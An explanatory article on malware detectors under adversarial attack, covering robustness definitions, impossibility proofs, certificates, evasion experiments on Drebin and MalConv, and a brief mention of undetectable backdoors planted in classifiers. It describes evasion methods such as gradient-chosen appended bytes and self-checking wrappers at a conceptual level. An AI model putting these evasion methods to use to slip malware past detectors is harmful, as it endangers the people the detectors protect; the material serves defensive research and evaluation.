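# Empirical tests and formal guarantees for malware detectors under adversarial attack

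## What a robust malware detector is, and what the 2021 survey found missing

Malware is software written to harm the people whose machines run it, for example by stealing data, spying, or locking files until someone pays. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that an analyst extracts from known malware and the product looks for in new files. Signatures are slow to write, and an attacker can evade them by encrypting or repacking the same program. There are also too many files to analyze by hand. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains the turn to machine learning by citing figures from the security company Kaspersky, which detected about 21.6 million unique malicious files in 2018 and 33.4 million in 2020. From here on, a malware detector means a program that extracts features from a file and has learned from labelled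 examples to label the file malicious or benign.

An attacker can fool such a detector by altering a malicious file so that it still does its work but is labeled benign. Researchers call the altered file an adversarial example and call the attack evasion. In the other main kind of attack, poisoning, the attacker alters the detector's training data. Most of the research is on evasion, and only three of the 26 attack papers that Li and colleagues tabulated concern poisoning.

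Many defences have followed, and papers proposing them usually report that the defended detector resists the attacks tried on it. Li and colleagues concluded that almost nobody had proved such resistance, and that no theory explained why a defence that works on its training files should work on other altered files. How serious these two gaps are depends on how robustness is defined.

### From a file to a label

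Write z for a file and φ(z) for its features, a list of numbers that describes it. A classifier c turns the list into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector f applies one after the other:

f(z) = c(φ(z))

The detector labels z malicious when f(z) is at least τ, a threshold that the defender picks. A lower τ catches more malware and also raises the false-positive rate, the share of benign files that the detector labels malicious. To train the detector, the defender collects n files z₁, …, zₙ with known labels y₁, …, yₙ and adjusts the detector's parameters θ so as to make the average error small:

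minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(zᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L is large when the score and label disagree, and no term in this sum represents an attacker. A detector trained this way is usually expected to work on new files because they are assumed to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the training files, but this assumption does not hold for an attacker's files.

Drebin, which Arp and colleagues published in 2014, is a detector for Android apps that extracts features from the app package without running the app. Four groups of features come from the manifest, the file that describes the app to the phone: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, its components, and the messages from other apps that it handles. Four more come from the disassembled code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions that the code actually uses, calls that can reach sensitive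 data, and network addresses. Each feature is either present or absent, so φ(z) is a long row of ones and zeros. For example, one position holds a 1 if the app requests permission to send text messages. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which adds up one weight for each feature present and compares the sum with a threshold.

MalConv (Raff et al., 2018) takes the raw bytes of a Windows program as input, up to a fixed length such as two megabytes, and uses no hand-picked features. The network replaces each byte value from 0 to 255 with a learned vector, then passes the sequence through convolutional and pooling layers to final layers that produce the score. Both φ and c are parts of this network and are learned during training.

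To change Drebin's score, an attacker has to change which permissions, calls or addresses appear in the app, but changing bytes that the program never executes can be enough to change MalConv's.

### How altered malware differs from an altered image

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns images, and its assumptions apply poorly to malware. An attacker who alters a photograph changes the pixels too little for a person to notice, which ensures that the picture still shows the same thing.

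Even a small change to malware can break it, since a single wrong byte can stop a program from running. Android requires an app to declare the permissions it uses in its manifest, so an attacker who deletes a declared permission to make the app look harmless may cause a runtime error. Features are also discrete and depend on one another. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, but the gradient-based methods used to find image attacks produce fractional values, which the attacker must round to a feature vector that some real file has. Malware also has no standard set of features comparable to an image's pixel grid, so each defender chooses a set, and the attacker can exploit whatever it leaves out.

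The change also does not need to be small, because nobody inspects the file by eye and an attacker can pad it with as much harmless code as the format permits. Li and colleagues observe that attacks which search directly among real files may produce large changes, which calls into question the value of studying small changes.

What limits the attacker is the manipulation set, which consists of all the changes that keep the file's function. For a given file z, write

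M(z) = { z′ : the attacker can make z′ from z, and z′ does what z does }

and let M(z) include z itself. An Android package tolerates added code and renamed classes, a Windows program tolerates added code and renamed sections, and a PDF tolerates dead code after its end. To express the condition that z′ does what z does, Li and colleagues suppose an oracle, an ideal judge that answers "true" when two files have the same function. In experiments a human analyst or a sandbox (an isolated machine that runs the file and records its behaviour) stands in for the oracle, and since the question is undecidable in general, no program could fill the role for every pair of files.

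Many researchers avoid this difficulty by working in the feature space, the set of vectors φ(z), instead of the problem space, the set of actual files. They alter the vector and assume that some working file corresponds to the result. Often no such file exists, or the nearest file they can build has extra features, so its vector differs from the one the attack computed.

The defender rarely knows every manipulation in M. The known part is written M̂ by Li and colleagues, who express the defender's knowledge as the ratio |M̂|/|M|. This ratio is convenient for ranking defences on paper, but it can mislead as a measure of safety. If one manipulation out of 100 defeats the detector every time, a defender who knows only the other 99 is no better off than one who knows none.

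### Four properties

Li and colleagues split robustness into four properties. In their formulas, Γ(z, z′) measures how much an attacker has changed a file, C(x, x′) measures the distance between two feature vectors, and ε, η, γ and ζ are constants between 0 and 1 that the defender wants to keep small.

- Representation robustness: similar files get similar features. If Γ(z, z′) ≈ 0 and the two files have the same function, then P[ C(φ(z), φ(z′)) ≤ ε ] > 1 − η.
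- Classification robustness: similar features get the same label. The formula needs a correction, given below.
- Detection robustness: files with the same function get similar features even when the files differ greatly. The formula is the one for representation robustness, with Γ(z, z′) ≫ 0 in place of Γ(z, z′) ≈ 0.
- Training robustness: a little poison does little harm. Let f′ be the detector that results when an attacker adds poisoned files numbering at most γ times the training set. Then for every file z with f(z) > τ, P[ f′(z) > τ ] > 1 − ζ.

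The survey's printed formula for classification robustness is

C(x, x′) ≤ ε → ( c(x) > τ and c(x′) > τ )

for any two feature vectors x and x′. Read literally, this makes every file malicious. Each vector lies at distance zero from itself, so setting x′ = x gives c(x) > τ for every x there is. The authors evidently meant an implication that starts from a malicious label:

( C(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x) > τ ) → c(x′) > τ

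In words, if the detector labels x malicious, it also labels malicious every x′ close to x.

Even in this form, the property cannot hold for all vectors in a useful detector. Suppose ε allows the attacker to flip one of Drebin's features. If the detector labels x malicious, it must also label each neighbour of x malicious, then each of their neighbours, and so on until it labels every app malicious. The property must therefore apply only to the vectors of actual malware, so that a boundary can run between them and benign software. It must also be accompanied by a false-positive rate, because a detector that labels everything malicious satisfies it.

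With a linear classifier, the property is easy to check. Suppose an app's score is 1.0 above the threshold and no weight exceeds 0.2 in absolute value. Changing four features cannot make the app look benign, because it lowers the score by at most 0.8. Li and colleagues infer that the main challenge lies in the features. In this example, one edit to the code might alter fifty features at once, and a guarantee for four features would not cover it. Detection robustness would handle such an edit, but it is the hardest of the four properties to obtain because it requires φ to give similar vectors to files that have the same function and perhaps nothing else in common.

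There is a further difficulty with the formulas that contain a probability. The definitions do not state what the probability ranges over. For a fixed φ, the natural reading is that it ranges over randomly drawn pairs of files, and an attacker does not draw at random. If 1% of the altered versions of each malware file land far from the original in feature space, the property holds with η just above 0.01, yet an attacker who can find that 1% may succeed with every file. What a defender wants to know is the robust risk, the probability that a malware file drawn from a population P has at least one altered version that gets through:

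R(P, M) = P over z drawn from P [ some z′ in M(z) has f(z′) < τ ]

The evasion rate in an experiment is the share of tested malware that a particular attack got past the detector. Robust risk counts what an attacker could do, so both the evasion rate and the losses that real attackers cause may be far lower than the robust risk.

### The two findings

Li and colleagues concluded that, across the defences as a whole, researchers had evaluated security properties by experiment but had not "rigorously proven" them, though they noted that provable security was emerging for small perturbations. They also concluded that there was "no theoretical evidence" that a defence's effectiveness on the training set "can generalize to other adversarial examples".

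Of the 23 entries in the survey's table of defences, 2 use what it calls verifiable learning, in which the defender computes a bound on the worst that a known set of changes can do and trains the detector against that bound. These are the work of Incer and colleagues (2018) on monotonic classifiers, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, and a method by Yizheng Chen and colleagues (2020) for PDF files. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, appears in seven entries, once in combination with other techniques. The table also lists the properties that each defence achieves, and the text often says that a defence "assures" one of them, but by the survey's own first finding, such an entry mostly records a good experimental result.

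The second finding needs some unpacking, because "other adversarial examples" covers two cases. In adversarial training the defender minimises

L(θ, D) + β L(θ, D′)

where D is the ordinary training set, D′ is a set of adversarial examples, L now stands for the average loss over a set, and β sets how much D′ counts. Somebody produced D′ by running some attack on some files. Success on D′ might fail to carry over to files outside the training set, even when the attack stays the same. It might also fail to carry over to other changes, even when the files stay the same. Li and colleagues put verifiable learning under the same finding. A bound that covers all known changes to a training file does settle the second case for that file and those changes, but it gives no bound for the next file.

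Some test results do carry over to new files despite this finding. If the defender runs one fixed attack on files that were not used in training, elementary statistics can show how close the measured success rate is likely to be to that attack's rate on the whole population, without any theory of malware. Defenders lack a guarantee about the worst change to a new file when they have observed only the changes that one attack found. Li and colleagues describe the same gap in practical terms, writing that adversarial training is only as effective as the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack.

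By May 2025 the first gap had narrowed a little. He, Mao and colleagues surveyed the field again in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (2025), starting from papers published at leading security venues between 2019 and 2024. They described certified defence, which guarantees that certain attacks do not exist, as "emerging but still exploratory" in malware detection. They attributed this partly to existing certificates measuring a change by a norm, such as the number of positions altered, because other fields had already worked out the mathematics for norms. Norms do not capture which changes a malware author can and cannot make to a file.

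On the second gap, He and colleagues reported that robust training typically relies on particular attacks, and that the resulting robustness "is poorly generalized against other attacks". Training also tends to use feature-space attacks because they are fast, but these often fail to match what an attacker can do to a real file. Their table lists 59 representative proposals, 26 of them defences, and they found that none of the 26 had been evaluated against real-world conditions.

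### From a measured evasion rate to the risk in use

Suppose a paper reports a 5% evasion rate against a defended detector. The detector's robust risk in use may differ from 5% for four reasons. The attack may have missed some evasions. The test files were a finite sample. The experimenter may have left out manipulations that real attackers can use. The malware in circulation may have changed since the test.

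To keep these apart, let the experimenter draw n files from a population P and allow the manipulations M̂. Let r be the measured evasion rate. Let s be the rate that a perfect search would have found on the same n files with the same manipulations. In use, the detector meets a population Q, and attackers have the full set M. Then

R(Q, M) − r = [ s − r ] + [ R(P, M̂) − s ] + [ R(P, M) − R(P, M̂) ] + [ R(Q, M) − R(P, M) ]

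The bracketed terms are, in order, the errors due to search, sample, manipulations and drift. The equation is only an identity, because its inner terms cancel, but the four errors behave differently and require different evidence.

The search error cannot be negative if the altered files still run and stay within M̂. An experiment that alters only feature vectors can break this condition by counting evasions that don't correspond to any working file. Running more attacks can shrink the error but cannot show that it has reached zero. If an attacker can add or leave alone each of 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. Bounding s from above therefore requires a proof that covers every combination. A certificate is such a proof for a single file, showing that no change in a stated set can alter the detector's label.

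The sampling error can be positive or negative, and it is the best understood of the four. If a perfect search would succeed on 12% of the population, s will usually fall within about two percentage points of 12% with 1,000 independent test files, and within about six with 100. Real test files are probably not fully independent, because malware comes in families that share code, so 1,000 files may contain far fewer than 1,000 separate cases. The calculation also doesn't apply to files the defender used to train the detector.

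The manipulation error is never negative either, since M̂ is part of M, and testing inside M̂ cannot reveal its size. Li and colleagues concluded that effective defences often require the defender to know the attacker's manipulation set, and that this is hard in practice. A proof does not help with this error unless it covers the missing manipulations. For example, a detector certified on every file against changed bytes may have no protection against inserted bytes.

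Drift can raise the risk or lower it. Most of the field has assumed that there is no drift, meaning that training and test files come from the same distribution. In Li and colleagues' table, 21 of the 23 defence entries make this assumption. They also list its failure as a possible root cause of adversarial malware. He and colleagues treat drift as a separate problem that degrades a detector after deployment even when nobody attacks it.

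An invented example shows how much the evasion rate can depend on the attack. One team runs an attack with 1,000 malware files and gets 50 past the detector, an evasion rate of 5%. A second team uses the same detector, files and manipulations with a better search and gets 120 past it, or 12%. The search error in the first test was therefore at least seven percentage points. A third team uses the same detector and files but adds more manipulations, and gets 400 past it, or 40%. The share of these files open to evasion under the larger manipulation set is therefore at least 40%.

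The new manipulations may not account for all of the last 28 points. The 12% was only a lower bound, and a perfect search with the old manipulations might have reached 20% or 30%. If somebody proved that no old manipulation works on the remaining 880 files, the new ones would account for the whole rise. Drift does not affect these figures, because all three teams used the same files. To estimate drift, a fourth team would have to repeat the third team's attack on next year's malware and assume that the attack misses about as many evasions there as it did on the old files.

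## Proofs of what no malware detector can guarantee

Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no detector can label every program correctly, using an argument he had first presented in 1984. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. A virus need not do damage under this definition, and one of Cohen's examples asks the user's permission and then compresses files to save space. The argument works for any behaviour that a program can either carry out or refrain from, including stealing data or locking files.

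### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Suppose D is a program that takes any program as input, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen uses D to build a new program, CV, which works as follows:

1. CV runs D on CV's own text.
2. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D flags CV as a virus, CV is harmless and D has raised a false alarm. If D does not flag CV, CV is a virus and D has missed it. D is wrong either way, so no such D exists. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case.

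The proof does not depend on how D works, so it also applies to a learned detector f. An attacker could try to use the same construction to evade f, by wrapping malware z in a program z′ that runs f on itself, runs z if the label is "benign", and otherwise exits. If f labels z′ benign, the attacker succeeds. If f labels z′ malicious, f is wrong, because z′ exits without running z. A defender should welcome this error, since no honest user needs a file that contains only dormant malware. Cohen's proof establishes that every detector errs on some program, but it gives no estimate of how many such programs there are or how much harm the errors do.

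Cohen drew the same conclusion about detectors that watch a program run. By his definition, a compiler is a virus when somebody uses it to compile a new version of itself. Only certain inputs trigger this, so a monitor would have to recognize those inputs by their appearance, which brings back the original problem. The argument is brief and somewhat loose, but the difficulty is real, because watching a program run harmlessly for an hour doesn't generally show what it will do in the next. A sandbox can answer a narrower question, such as whether a program infects anything in its first million steps on a given input, by running it for that many steps and checking.

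Cohen also noted that any particular virus is detectable. For example, his sample virus marks infected files with the string 1234567, and a scanner can look for that string until the attacker changes it. Chess and White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) showed that this is no longer true if "a virus" means a family of programs that produce one another, as happens when a virus rewrites itself with each copy. Each program in the family they describe runs a subroutine on its own text. If the subroutine returns "true", the program exits. Otherwise it spreads and replaces the subroutine with a random program. For any detector C, some program in the family has C as its subroutine, and C is wrong about that program for the same reason that D was wrong about CV.

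*Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog 3OHA, compares the two results. Cohen showed that for every detector there is a virus it gets wrong, while Chess and White found a single virus that no detector classifies correctly in every case. They take this to mean that, in practice, having a copy of a virus does not always make it possible to build a detector for it that has no false positives.

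This limit extends beyond viruses. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property for all programs. In the case of malware, we can turn any program h into a program p that runs h in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then locks the user's files if h ever finishes. Then p is malicious if and only if h finishes. A perfect malware detector would therefore reveal whether h finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every h.

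These theorems strictly apply only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so one could in principle follow its execution until a state recurs. This is impractical because even one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states.

### Whether two files do the same thing

Cohen's paper also proves that no program can always determine whether an altered file still does what the original did, although most papers assume an oracle that can. Suppose D now compares two programs and reports whether they are equivalent. Cohen writes two programs, P₁ and P₂, that are identical except in how they respond to D's result for the pair, and D is wrong whichever result it returns. If D returns "equivalent", P₁ prints 1 and P₂ prints 0, so they differ. If D returns "different", neither prints anything, so they are equivalent.

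The program h from the proof above also gives an undecidability result closer to evasion. Given malware z, let z′ be a program that runs h in isolation and then runs z. Apart from the delay, z′ behaves like z if and only if h finishes. So even for a single fixed malware z, no program can decide for every file whether the file is in the manipulation set M(z).

Experimenters approximate the oracle by running both files and comparing their behavior. If two programs always finish and differ on some input, trying one input after another will eventually expose the difference, but no number of matching runs proves that the programs are equivalent. A sandbox test can therefore count a broken file as a successful evasion if the broken part never ran. It can also count working malware as broken if the malware detects the sandbox and hides its malicious behavior.

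Attackers have an easier task than the oracle. Undecidability rules out a single method that can tell, for every pair of files, whether the two behave the same, but many particular pairs have easy proofs. For example, an attacker who appends bytes that a program never reads can be sure that the program still works, because the file format guarantees it.

### Guarantees that remain possible

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) stresses that the problem isn't hopeless just because it is impossible to solve in general. It does have to be redefined, and one way is to give up accuracy on benign files. A detector that flags every file has zero robust risk against any attacker, so a useful guarantee must also bound the false-positive rate on a stated population of benign files.

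A less absurd detector of the same type could use a list of 10,000 approved harmless programs and flag every file that is not identical to one of them. No altered malware would get through. The false-positive rate would be the share of benign files missing from the list, which might be tolerable on a cash machine but would be hopeless on a programmer's laptop, where each newly compiled program would set off an alarm. Cohen similarly concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy then known for computer systems as a whole, and that cautious approximations tend to push a system toward isolation, since each wrongly refused file makes sharing less useful. He also pointed out that an interpreter for a language such as LISP or Basic can run an infectious program without itself changing. An approved list therefore has to cover scripts as well as interpreters.

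The other way is to limit the attacker. Suppose a guarantee covers only the files that result from overwriting ten particular bytes of z. There are 256¹⁰ of these, about 10²⁴, and the detector halts on each one, so whether any of them gets a benign label is decidable. The answer depends only on the detector's output for each file, not on what the file does when it runs. Trying them all would take too long, but the structure of a detector can make that unnecessary. If a detector reads only the first two megabytes of a file, then appending bytes to a longer file cannot change the label, and this proof covers infinitely many altered files.

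The stated set can safely include broken files, because proving that the detector flags them too only makes the guarantee stronger than the defender needs. Certificates therefore have an advantage over experiments, which need some stand-in for the oracle. But the manipulation error remains for any edit outside the stated set.

### Proofs about behaviour

Lists of permitted byte changes describe only crudely what malware authors do. Before machine learning dominated the field, some researchers tried to prove that a detector would recognize malware by its behaviour despite whole classes of obfuscation, meaning transformations that change a program's code but preserve what it does. The main example is *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007).

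Their detector D takes a program P and a known piece of malware M, and D(P, M) = 1 means that it reports P as infected with M or a variant of M. For an obfuscation O, they call D

- complete if, for every M, D(P, M) = 1 whenever P contains O(M);
- sound if, for every M, P contains O(M) whenever D(P, M) = 1.

A malware detector is complete if it detects all malware and sound if it raises no false alarms. A detector that flags every program is complete for every obfuscation but unsound.

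Dalla Preda and colleagues define "contains" by comparing programs' traces. A trace records the next command and the contents of the program's variables and memory at each step. They discard the commands and keep their effects. P contains the unobfuscated M if some part of P can produce every sequence of effects that M can. For each obfuscation, they also discard whatever details the obfuscation alters and compare what is left. If the obfuscation renames variables, for instance, the comparison ignores names.

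A proof in this framework has two steps. The first shows that the real detector, which works on program files, gives the same answers as an idealized detector that works on traces. The second shows that the idealized detector is sound or complete for the obfuscation in question. Dalla Preda and colleagues used this method to prove that a detector by Christodorescu and others was complete for several common obfuscations. An earlier paper had already proved it sound.

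These proofs don't contradict Cohen's, because they assume that the detector's analysis tools are perfect. One of these tools takes an executable and returns its exact control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which the instructions can run. No real tool can do that for every executable, because computing the exact graph is undecidable.

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) challenged this kind of assumption in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*. Static analysis means examining code without running it. They obscured malware's control flow and use of memory with opaque constants, values that are always the same when the program runs but that an analysis tool cannot work out from the code. They reported that the transformed malware evaded advanced semantics-based detectors. They also gave a form of the constants that is provably hard for any static analyser to work out. The theorem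 of Dalla Preda and colleagues still holds, but it applies only if the analysis tools succeed, and an attacker can make them fail.

Running the program reveals the constants but creates other problems. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar examined taint-tracking, which marks data from a chosen source and follows it as the program runs. They judged the technique quite robust for catching attacks on benign software but found several difficulties in applying it to software that may itself be malicious.

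### How hard it is to check a trained model

Whether an evasion exists is decidable for a trained model and a finite set of feature vectors, but deciding it may take far too long. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves that finding the smallest evasion is NP-hard for a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the scores of many decision trees. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete when the networks use ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. No known method solves every case of such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

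A fast and exact method for checking whether an attacker can evade a tree ensemble, if it worked for all tree ensembles, would also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every condition in a list, where the conditions look like "a or b or not c". Any such list can be turned into a tree ensemble in which each letter is a feature and each condition has a small tree that outputs 1 if the features violate it and 0 otherwise. The ensemble labels a file malicious if the outputs add up to at least 1. If the attacker can set the features freely, an evasion exists exactly when some choice satisfies every condition.

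These theorems describe the worst case, and the model a defender actually trains may be much easier to check. Kantchelian and colleagues themselves used a general-purpose optimization solver to compute the exact smallest evasions for ensembles trained on handwritten digits. Katz and colleagues checked properties of networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, although some checks took hours.

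The defender can also choose a model that is easy to check. With a single decision tree, the defender can count how many features of a malware file would have to change for it to reach each leaf labelled benign. The smallest count is the exact number of changes needed to evade detection. Another option is a checker that computes a cautious bound and sometimes returns "don't know". It will fail to certify some files that are robust to attack, but every certificate it issues is valid.

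Defenders cannot rely on hardness results for protection, because an attacker needs only one evasion of one detector, and it need not be the smallest. Even when a problem is intractable in the worst case, random guessing can solve most of the instances that arise in practice.

### What a proof in the style of cryptography would need

Cryptographers use proof by reduction to show that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a problem believed to be hard. Li and colleagues proposed adapting this method to malware detectors, hoping for guarantees ideally as rigorous as those in cryptography.

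Digital signatures show how the method works. A signer holds a secret key, and anyone can check signatures with the matching public key. Cryptographers first define a game in which the attacker may request signatures on messages of his choice and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. They then pick a problem they believe is hard, such as factoring large random numbers. Finally, they give a reduction, which is a procedure that converts any attacker who often wins the game into a program that often factors such numbers. If factoring is hard, no efficient attacker wins often, even with methods nobody has thought of yet.

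Dalla Preda and colleagues compare their results to cryptography because both depend on an assumption. A cryptographic proof assumes that the attacker cannot solve some problem, whereas their proofs assume that the defender can solve, perfectly and with no computational effort, a problem known to be unsolvable in general.

In a game for malware detection, a referee might train a detector, confirm that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and give the attacker a malware file z drawn from a population. The attacker returns a file z′ and wins if z′ does what z does and the detector labels it benign. The referee cannot always tell who has won, because functional equivalence is undecidable. Requiring the attacker to build z′ from an agreed list of edits, each known to preserve function, would let the referee check the result, but the guarantee would no longer cover attackers who use other edits.

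It is much less clear which hard problem to use. The NP-hardness of checking tree ensembles is not enough, because cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly generated instance, and these theorems only prove that some instances are hard. The signer also has a secret key, whereas an attacker with a full copy of an ordinary detector has all the information the detector uses.

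*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) shows that the approach can work for at least one learning task. In this artificial task, small changes that fool the classifier exist, but no efficient attacker can find them without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. In outline, each example comes with a digital signature on its content, encoded so that small changes cannot erase it. The classifier detects tampering by checking the signature, unless the attacker can forge one. The paper also proves that such a gap between efficient attackers and computationally unlimited ones can exist only if some problems in NP are hard on average.

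The construction assumes that an honest source signs each example before the attacker touches it, and that the attacker can make only limited changes. Neither assumption holds for malware, because the attacker writes the original file as well as the altered one and can rewrite as much as he likes. Trusted developers could instead sign benign software, and the detector could flag everything else. The security of this detector does reduce to that of the signature scheme, since getting an altered file past it without a developer's key requires forging a signature. But it is the approved list again, with a signature in place of each entry. All unsigned benign software becomes a false positive, and a signature proves who released a program but doesn't prove that the program is harmless.

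So far, attackers have found it easier than defenders to use cryptographic hardness, probably because they write the program and can build a hard problem into it. Wang's *Using Mobile Agent Results to Create Hard-To-Detect Computer Viruses* (2000) describes viruses whose signatures, even those visible at run time, are hard to determine unless a cryptographic assumption fails, though Wang presented the result as only of theoretical interest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a robust classifier so that anyone with a secret key can change the label of any input by altering it slightly. Someone without the key who only submits inputs and reads the labels cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust original.

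## Experiments that attack a detector and count the evasions

Most evidence about how well malware detectors withstand attack comes from experiments in which researchers attack a detector and count how often they succeed.

1. The researchers choose a detector, set its threshold so that its false-positive rate is acceptable, and collect malware that it labels correctly before the attack.
2. They state what the attacker knows about the detector and which changes he can make to a file.
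3. They run the attack on each file until the detector labels the file benign or the attack has used up its budget, which may be a number of queries, altered bytes or hours.
4. They check that the altered files still do what the originals did.
5. They report the evasion rate.

Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the complete model and its training data. A black-box attacker can only submit files and observe the output, and "gray box" covers everything in between. The output may be a score or just a label. A score is more useful because it shows whether a change has moved the file closer to the threshold. Black-box attackers often train their own detector, called a surrogate, and practise on it before they query the real target.

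In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran black-box attacks on four Android detectors, using 100 malware apps from each of two collections. The attacker could query a detector up to 40 times per app, see its score, and make up to 300 changes to the app, such as adding permissions or disguising web addresses. Of the 100 apps in the older collection, 94 evaded Drebin, one of the four detectors.

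Researchers rely on such experiments largely because they work on any detector. An attack that needs only labels can test a neural network, a tree ensemble or a commercial product whose workings are secret, whereas a proof has to be based on the calculation inside the model. Experiments also need no agreed measure of distance between programs. Certificates usually cover changes up to some size, but an experimenter can list the permitted edits without limiting their total size. A successful attack also produces a file that the defender can study.

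Long run times can limit these experiments. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) needed about a month to run every configuration of an attack on Android apps, so they tested only one random split of their data into training and test files.

### What the count proves

One altered file that still works and that the detector labels benign is enough to prove that the detector has a weakness. When an attack fails on a file, a different attack might still succeed, so the evasion rate is a lower bound on the share of tested files that could be altered to evade the detector.

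Statistics can bound the success rate of the attack itself. Suppose an attack fails on all of 1,000 malware files, drawn independently from a population on which it would succeed with probability p. The chance of seeing no success is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds on less than about 0.3% of the population. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of files, so 100 files with no evasions give a bound of about 3%. The same 3% applies to 1,000 related files that carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

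A stronger attack has its own p, which this calculation does not bound. For example, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, trained MalConv on 12.5 million Windows programs and attacked it with samples of 400 malware files, adding bytes to the end of each file. When they added 10,000 random bytes, no file evaded detection. By the formula above, random appending succeeds on less than 0.75% of such malware. They then chose the 10,000 bytes using the model's gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, and 71% of the files evaded detection. Both attacks added the same number of bytes in the same place, so the difference came entirely from how the bytes were chosen.

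If several skilled teams with full access to a detector try different methods and all fail to evade it, evasions are probably hard to find. But we can't calculate a bound on robust risk from their failures, because we don't know how the next team's method will relate to theirs.

### Weak attacks and adaptive attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the images that fooled the classifier. Rounding pixel values, for example, makes the classifier's score flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it cannot make progress. Athalye and colleagues kept such steps when they computed the label but replaced them with smooth approximations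 when they computed the gradient. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. By 2020 most researchers proposing new defences were trying to include one in their evaluations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences that had been evaluated this way and circumvented all of them. The original evaluations had often used nominally adaptive attacks that were poorly matched to the defence. Readers therefore need to know how researchers designed an adaptive attack and how much effort they put into it, not only that they tried one.

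*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for such tests. Authors should state exactly what the attacker knows and can do, attack the defence adaptively, report performance on ordinary inputs, and publish their code. The paper also lists signs that an attack isn't working properly: its success rate falls when its budget grows, it does worse with many small steps than with a single step, it does worse with full knowledge than without it, or a simple random search beats it.

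A usual check on an attack against an image classifier is that it should always succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change the image, because it can then replace the whole picture. This check has to change for malware. An attacker who may only append bytes cannot remove the original program, and in a sample that Suciu and colleagues examined, 13% of the files were already longer than the two megabytes that MalConv reads, so appending bytes to them could not affect the label. A success rate below 100% may therefore reflect the limits on permitted changes rather than a faulty attack.

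Suciu and colleagues implemented an earlier attack that updates the appended bytes over many steps. It never succeeded, although their own single-step attack had a 71% success rate. By the rule about small steps, this failure reveals a problem with the attack and is little evidence that MalConv is robust. Consistent with this, Suciu and colleagues found that some bytes kept cycling through the same few values.

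The other result comes from McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), whose *REPLICANT* is probably the most careful recent comparison of search methods. They gave every attacker the same list of code snippets to insert, all taken from benign Android apps. The attackers had 20 queries per app, saw only labels, and could practise on a surrogate whose training files differed from the target's. The REPLICANT attack uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach a program on the surrogate which snippet to add next and when to query. The program gets a large reward for an evasion and a small penalty for each insertion and each failed query.

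The table gives the mean evasion rates for four of the seven detectors when the surrogate and the target were the same type and used the same features. The linear classifier is Drebin's, RAMDA is a neural network designed for robustness, and DRMD was itself trained by reinforcement learning. APG is Pierazzi and colleagues' search method, and AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid are other published attacks.

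| Detector | Random choice | AdvDroidZero | EvadeDroid | APG | REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 74.2% | 73.5% | 84.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Random forest | 70.7% | 72.1% | 69.9% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| RAMDA | 82.6% | 81.3% | 72.0% | 64.5% | 99.9% |
| DRMD | 16.8% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 25.2% | 90.2% |

At least 90.2% of apps could be changed to evade DRMD, but AdvDroidZero, which was permitted the same changes, had an evasion rate of only 14.5%. A developer who tested DRMD with AdvDroidZero alone might have concluded that reinforcement learning produces robust detectors. DRMD was still the hardest of the seven detectors to evade, but only by about three percentage points.

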